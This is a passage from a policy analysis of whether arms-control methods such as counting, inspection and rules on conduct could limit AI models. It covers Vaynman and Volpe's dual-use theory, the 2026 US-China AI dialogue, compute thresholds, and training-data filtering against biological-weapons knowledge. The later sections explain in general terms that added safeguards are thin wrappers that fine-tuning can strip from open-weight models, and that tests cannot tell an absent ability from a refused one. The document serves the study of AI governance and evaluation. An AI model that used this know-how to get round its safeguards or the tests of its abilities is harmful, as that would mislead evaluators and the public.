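The fullest argument against limiting the models comes from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of arms control in general by two political scientists. They note that almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet governments have managed to control only some of these technologies. They explain the difference by two properties.

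Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability as how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. In their account, it depends on physical appearance, on whether engineers develop the two versions differently, and on where and how the owner deploys them. They also include how fast one version can become the other, although the history of bombers shows that a system can be easy to recognise and still quick to convert. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more intrusive inspections have to be.

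Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high for cheap technologies with many uses. The degree of integration determines how much inspectors might learn about matters outside the treaty. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host's army, but one in a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

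A treaty has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the parties. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 technologies that governments have used to arm themselves. They assessed some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prospects for a treaty | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology |
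| Hard to tell apart | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspections | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Modest, with limited inspections or none | 16, including aircraft, ships and cruise missiles |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Worst: the "dead zone" | 5: cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006 |

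They judge that 23 of the cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Rockets are a good illustration because they moved from one group to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s space rockets were larger and flew from well-known pads, while ICBMs stood in silos. American intelligence could easily tell them apart, Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit ICBMs.

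In space technology, by contrast, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal information that was too risky to disclose.

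Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI belongs in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will look alike because any sign of their purpose lies in the code. Inspectors would need to examine the inner workings of each system, and governments would refuse because the same technology would be used throughout their armed forces and industries. They recommend that states "focus more on managing behaviors than on limiting capabilities". Governments would then watch for the effects of forbidden actions, without having to know who has developed or owns what.

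The theory explains a good deal, but its conclusion about AI is less secure than its conclusions about rockets and satellites. Vaynman and Volpe tested it on 24 technologies, all of them weapons or the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so they are extending the theory beyond the cases they tested. They also classify cruise missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian technology, since civilians do not own any. The START negotiators could not find a way to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, and the classification does not cover that distinction.

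Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of chemical and biological technology also gives some reason for hope. They score the two identically for recent decades, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put chemical technology among the cases where inspections can work and biotechnology in the dead zone. Governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons in 1993, although chemical companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Wide civilian use therefore does not rule out a treaty with inspections, though AI is likely to have far more military uses than poison gas.

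Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar recommendation from historical precedent. They compare a ban on all military AI to 19th-century governments agreeing on "No industrialization", but note that those governments did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas. States could likewise ban particular military uses of AI. One option is to regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how an uncrewed warship must act near other ships, so the other side would not need to know which algorithm steered it.

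Lamberth and Scharre also consider measures closer to counting. They point out that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Similarly, they suggest that if governments feared swarms of intelligent drones that kill people, they could ban all small armed drones, including unintelligent ones, because an inspector can see a drone's size and weapons but not its software. They also think that controlling large amounts of computing could effectively limit who trains the most capable models, but would be much less effective once a trained model has leaked.

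In their survey, complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit some uses and forbid others, which is a reason for caution about rules on conduct. Germany and Britain both avoided bombing cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

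Rules on conduct are attractive for AI because they leave beneficial uses alone and do not require inspectors to enter a company or an army. A ban on AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids would apply equally to large, small and undeclared models.

Vaynman and Volpe concede that governments can respond only after the damage is done, but they think this may be tolerable. It probably is for many cyberattacks, where the victim survives and can retaliate, but responding afterward would be useless against the disaster that MIRI fears. Attackers can also be hard to identify. Dodge and Hochberg describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's tool against about 30 targets and succeeded against roughly four. Anthropic could observe the campaign because the attackers were using a service that it ran. If they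 had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the victims would have had to identify them without a developer's help.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted at all

Dodge and Hochberg reject all three approaches. In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, they accuse both the American and the Chinese governments of a "category error", namely treating AI as if it were a kind of weapon that a treaty could count and limit. They say that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. (A note at the end of the paper says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section in which the phrase first appears, with editing by Dodge and Hochberg.)

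Their best example is a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and part of a protein design in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". A missile that switched from a conventional to a nuclear role would at least need a different warhead. This is a good argument against any treaty that depends on determining what a model is for, and it supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that the uses are indistinguishable.

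That argument is weaker against counting every model above a threshold. START I counted ICBMs regardless of what they carried, and MIRI's draft would count training runs regardless of what the model will do. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power, too, is unsuited to inspections or ceilings. But they also want the United States to deny advanced chips, chip-making tools and cloud access to China and its allies, which requires knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They report that these controls now leak badly. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. An international register of chips would face the same smuggling, but the Chinese government would help if it kept its word.

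Their second objection is that China would cheat on a treaty because its ruling party controls the courts, while the United States would obey because its courts would enforce it. They add that China is behind and would benefit from slowing the leader. This argument applies to a treaty with China on any subject, and only verification that does not depend on trust can answer it. New START's inspections provided such verification for missiles, but nobody has yet shown that inspections could do so for AI.

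### Promises without a treaty

In practice, governments and companies have relied mostly on promises. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test their systems for security before release. The Seoul commitments followed in 2024. In 2023 the US State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By the end of 2024 more than 50 governments had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

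Like the 1991 declarations on SLCMs, these are not legally enforceable, but they are looser. The SLCM declarations at least required yearly figures under an agreed ceiling, while a company that signed the Seoul commitments chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. The promise about nuclear weapons is even harder to check. Lamberth and Scharre single out limits on AI in nuclear command as a rule where an adversary probably could not observe compliance.

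They argue, however, that legal status seems to matter little to whether arms control succeeds. Governments comply mostly because they fear that others will respond in kind, and the naval withdrawals of 1991 worked without a treaty. That is encouraging for informal commitments on AI, but only if the other side would notice a breach. It could notice an attack on its power grid, but perhaps not a secret training run.

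### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not proposed any limit on models to each other. During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

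The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", following President Trump's preferred term for all AI. China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", although according to Stan both leaders had agreed to use the American term. The difference may be only one of translation. But if one side later decides that the channel is for the most advanced models and the other that it covers any AI system, they will have the kind of argument that START I's negotiators tried to prevent with an annex of definitions.

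In November, the US and China were still working out the details of a direct alert channel for AI incidents. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and that the two governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

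The closest precedent is the pair of round-the-clock centres through which the United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches. Such a channel can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not restrict what either side builds. The exchange on testing could matter more in the long run, because two governments that wanted to exempt models without dangerous abilities would first have to agree on how to test for those abilities.

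MIRI's *Summary* expects any agreement to grow in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and later negotiate verifiable limits. The September agreement includes part of the second stage but not the promise from the first.

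American officials do not seem to want the later stages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. China has called for international rules and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way for Beijing to write the rules and slow down the leader.

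## Do the lessons of missiles and bombers hold for AI models?

Any treaty that exempted some AI models would depend on tests of what those models can do. The United States and China plan to exchange good practice on such tests. START I could exempt a conventional bomber because the aircraft lacked equipment that inspectors knew how to look for. If a developer called an AI model safe, inspectors would need to know whether the model lacked a dangerous ability or had it but refused requests to use it.

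### Lacking an ability or refusing to use it

The technicians who converted a B-52H took out the switch that enables the weapons' codes, and an inspector can see that it is gone. Engineers cannot yet tell everything a language model can do by examining its parameters, so they give it tasks and look at the results. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have refused, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

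The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes one of the more realistic tests. Novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A large difference is good evidence that the model is dangerous. A small difference is weaker evidence that it is safe, since more skilled or more patient people might have got more out of it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank briefing, adds that current tests miss some risky abilities because they emerge only after testing.

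In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could not show that their own models lacked a dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic put stronger protections around Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies handled doubt by assuming the worse case, as START I did with a bomber that inspectors could not recognise. But they made the judgement themselves, and no other party had a right to challenge it.

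The evidence from 2026 is no more reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the safety level the company had chosen but wrote that its process for choosing "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major version. That is one commentator's opinion, but evaluators with much better access have also struggled. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. The title of another METR report from the same month says that the abilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

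Safeguards make the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that extra training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes an ability seem to be gone.

The best evidence that an ability is absent comes from testers who try hard to restore it and fail. A treaty could give inspectors the right to try, much as Russia would have needed a right to test the circuits in a converted bomber. But a failed attempt would show only that one team could not restore the ability in the time it had.

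### Where civil and military uses blur

Hickey, writing from OpenAI, applied Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to each stage of a model's life. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, asked how well an outsider could tell civil from military use at each one:

- Data and algorithms reveal almost nothing, because the same text and methods serve any purpose.
- Computing power is a little better. A site that trains the largest models uses so much electricity and water that satellites and sensors might find it, though they could not show what the model was for.
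- Software is in the middle, since a customer-service system can be adapted for military communications.
- Weapons hardware is the easiest to read, because a missile or a drone can do only a few things.

Hickey illustrates the last point with Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles. The United States could deploy it against Iran without greatly worrying Russia, because it would have done little against Russia's long-range missiles. A general-purpose model offers no such reassurance, because one that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict the path of a long-range one.

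Military and civilian needs overlap most in science, engineering and military research, where an army and a company want the same analytical skill. They overlap less for drones, which need compact models that run quickly on board. Governments can often estimate a missile's range, but nobody can predict precisely what a new model will be good at, and armed forces test theirs in secret.

Like Lamberth and Scharre, Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons to limits on models. Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let governments fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and the digital version would let them test one another's models. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could easily change the software.

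Part of this is now out of date. Hickey wrote in July 2024 that the models of the time had little ability to cause harm and that civilian progress brought few military gains. Both claims became hard to defend in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities. But those discoveries support the underlying argument that civilian and military uses would become harder to separate.

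A treaty would also need a somewhat different line from the one between civil and military, because a university's biology model could be more dangerous than an army's translation software. The START negotiators had an easier distinction to draw, since whether a warhead is nuclear is a physical fact.

### Abilities a model never learned

A developer can add safeguards to a finished model or keep dangerous material out of its training. People who have their own copy of the model can remove those safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether keeping dangerous material out of training has a longer-lasting effect.

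They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms typical of research on biological threats. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. A milder filter sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a second program, which classified them by meaning and kept some. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computation.

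The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because a model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of the four answers. The team removed the questions that other models could guess, and scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare them.

On that last form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. Models with added safeguards did about as well, as long as nobody tampered with them. When the team tried to restore the knowledge with further training, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the models with added safeguards could withstand.

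In New START terms, filtering is closer to the welded sleeve on the B-1B than to the missing switch on the B-52H. But the models in the experiment were small and weak even for their size, far from the ones a treaty would cover, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the skill to apply them. A filtered model could also use dangerous material included in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

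O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to do a hundred could probably do more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding expert material to train on. The harmless stand-in they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. That is close to the Air Force's estimate of about $150,000 to restore nuclear capability to one B-52H. But the Air Force would have to pay for every aircraft, while someone who had converted one model could copy it for almost nothing.

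Filtering training data seems to work only for some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking skill is probably a hard case because it builds on ordinary programming. Filtering out everything that teaches a model to find software faults would also leave it unable to repair them.

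An inspector would need the training records to confirm that any of this had happened. Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered their data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. A developer would also have to plan for the exemption before training began. Missile designers had to plan ahead in a similar way under START I, which exempted newer conventional air-launched missiles only if they were distinguishable from nuclear ones.

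### Weights with no owner

Every inspection in the arms treaties relied on someone who could be held responsible for the weapon. The owner declared where it was, opened the container and explained any odd reading. Once a model's weights are public, no one can answer for every copy in this way. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December. Inspectors could ask Amazon how it trained Ergo and what it filtered out, but Amazon could not tell them who has a copy now or what those people have done to it.

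The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says that once the public can download a model, nobody can roll back all existing copies. An open-weight model could therefore never leave a treaty's count the way a missile type could leave New START's.

Existing export controls are weaker still. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with military uses, covers software for developing weapons. The Centre for Future Generations points out that both the arrangement and the European Union's rules exempt software that is "generally available to the public". Publishing a model may therefore take it outside the rules, as well as making it impossible to recall.

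O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a treaty restricted in closed models could be publicly available within about a year, unless the treaty also covered releases. Inspection would be useful only before publication, and inspectors would have to test the model as if its safeguards had already been removed. Such a strict rule would have a real drawback, because open weights let outside researchers study how models work and find their flaws. *Deep Ignorance* released its models for that reason.

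### What counting would cost

Counting conventional ballistic missiles required little sacrifice, because the United States wanted only a "niche" force of them and neither country had any in service. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI services, often for work or study, and many businesses have built their products on the same few models.

How much users would lose depends on what rules apply to the models that are counted. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers but sets no limit, so users may hardly notice. Under a cap like START I's, governments would have to decide which models to do without. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so they would lose future ones instead, including any that would have helped with medicine or science. Hickey calls controls on computing power a coarse tool because they reduce civilian and military capacity alike.

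When the conventional version was valuable, as with bombers, the two governments exempted it under certain conditions. The case for exempting general-purpose AI is much stronger than it was for the B-52, because so many people depend on it, but it is much harder to tell that an AI model is harmless and much easier to convert it to harmful use.

### Operations as the unit of account

Counting every model avoids having to find out what each one can do, but the treaty must then count something that inspectors can measure and that rises with the danger. Proposals and laws have mostly chosen training compute. A disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026 gives reason to doubt that choice. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing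 the frontier*). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish as adding that many had taken far fewer, and that outsiders tended to overestimate the figure.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at exactly this level. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the definition. This does limited damage because the law places its duties on companies. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, one such model is a "frontier developer", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

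The next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because a project too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models, and he guessed that Anthropic's strongest, the Fable series, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods are three times as efficient, matching the first Fable model would still take about 10²⁶.

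The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A secret project would need roughly 6,300 of them, running without a break, to finish in six months, and they would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. Hiding that many chips from inspectors would be hard but not impossible. If methods became three times as efficient, 2,100 chips would be enough. If that happened every year, then in a little over four years a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the draft's upper limit.

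Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in training methods bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method saves a tenth of the effort at 10²⁰ operations and three quarters at 10²⁵. A small secret project would then gain less from the same published ideas than the leading companies, which supports the case for compute limits. But Davidson was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, and he thought the effect on that question was small, so it would be unwise to base a treaty on this effect.

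In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on another quantity, pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first of two main stages of training. The model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well.

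Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not measure anything a model gains in the second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these figures. A lower loss and a higher index are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Index of overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
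| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains or tests the model, and that a limit might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare trends but not figures. START I's negotiators could not have used a warhead number that each side calculated in its own way.

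Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips and publish the share that goes to each purpose. In their illustration, a company that is not holding back uses 66 per cent of its computing to make models more capable, and one that is holding back uses 20 per cent. They acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Their method would count reinforcement learning, which measuring loss would miss, and would not depend on the size of any single training run. It would require auditors to see a company's internal records, whereas missile silos could be counted from space.

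### One training run, four models

Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on one training run and makes four products from it:

- a public version with safeguards, which users reach through the company's website;
- a version for vetted users, with the same weights and fewer safeguards;
- an open-weight version, with safeguards that the company added after training;
- a smaller model, which learns from the large one's answers in a further run of 5 × 10²³ operations.

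The table shows how each would fare under the three positions and under START I's presumption that a variant counts as the dangerous one unless inspectors can tell the variants apart.

| Variant | Line at 10²⁵ operations | Line at 10²⁶ | Test of ability | Rules on conduct | START I's presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Counts | Exempt | Depends on what inspectors test | No count; the company may notice misuse | Counts |
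| Vetted users | Counts | Exempt | Counts | No count; the company may notice misuse | Counts |
| Open-weight | Counts | Exempt | Counts | No count; nobody may notice misuse | Counts |
| Smaller | Exempt | Exempt | Unknown until tested | No count; depends on who runs it | Counts until shown to be different |

The two compute lines come from the AI Act and SB 53, and switching between them changes the result for three of the four models. MIRI's draft would have forbidden the large run and allowed the smaller model only with approval and monitoring. The smaller model falls below both lines in the table because most of the computation behind it was done in the first run. A treaty could close this gap by counting the first run's operations toward the second's total, but inspectors would then have to know which model's answers the smaller model had learned from.

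The public version's result on the ability test depends on whether inspectors test the website or the underlying weights. On the website, the safeguards may stop every dangerous request, in which case the model passes. The weights are the same file that vetted users have. Inspectors could easily prove this by comparing digital fingerprints, which match for identical files and change if anyone alters a single parameter. Missile inspectors never had a tag this good, but matching fingerprints don't show that either file is safe.

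START I's presumption gives the simplest answer for the first three, because the company cannot point to any lasting difference between them. The smaller model has the best chance of an exemption, because anyone can check that it differs in size and the company could try to show that it differs in ability too. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues durably removed an unwanted ability by training small models on another model's filtered output. The company would still have to give inspectors access to the model so they could try to restore the ability.

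The drafters would also have to decide whether the first three count once or three times. Counting them once makes sense if the count is meant to measure what the company can do, because the second and third versions add nothing to that. The open-weight version, however, gives the same ability to everyone else. Arms control has separate rules for transfers, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on nuclear powers giving their weapons to others, and an AI treaty would need a rule on releases as well as a count.

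The result would be different if the company had kept the dangerous material out of the original training run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could then give trusted users the filtered model and a separate library of restricted material. The public and vetted versions would share the same harmless weights, and inspectors could watch the library, much as START I's inspectors could check that a base for conventional bombers had no nuclear cruise missiles. The open-weight version would also be safer to release. This works only for dangers that come from knowledge, and only if filtering succeeds in models far larger than those researchers have tested.

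### Copies, speed and private owners

Missiles are expensive to duplicate, so a treaty that limited their number also limited the damage they could do. A model's weights fit in a fairly small file, as Hickey notes, and copying them takes no factory. A limit of ten models would therefore do little to limit how many copies were running. The best reply is that every working copy needs chips, which are physical, so a treaty could count chips as START I counted silos. The Centre for Future Generations agrees that hardware is easier to trace than software, but it warns that the chips in use when it wrote could not report their location or shut down on command, and that adding these features would take time and money. Counting chips would limit how many AI agents could run at once, but it would not stop one person with a few chips and a dangerous open-weight model.

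A second difficulty is the speed of change. The B-52H has been in service since the early 1960s, so a rule written for it in 1991 still made sense in 2010. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the last was well ahead of the best model the public could use. A treaty that took a year to negotiate might describe models that nobody wanted any more. The most practical answer is to fix the procedure in the treaty and let a standing body adjust the numbers. SB 53 does something like this, because the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. This is harder between rival governments. New START's commission, for example, could discuss a new kind of weapon but could not delay it.

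The third difference is that armed forces owned the missiles, so a government that signed a treaty could order them to comply. The leading AI models belong to private companies that compete with one another. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. METR could at least state that Anthropic had removed evidence and list the subjects it could not discuss.

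Domestic law offers the best reply, because governments can require their own companies to accept outside scrutiny before those governments promise anything to one another. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

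Chemical companies have accepted treaty inspectors. But while a Californian official can reassure Californians by checking an American company's records, China would want to send its own inspectors, as Russia did to American bomber bases. The Chinese inspectors would see secrets worth more to a rival than what they could learn inside a B-52.
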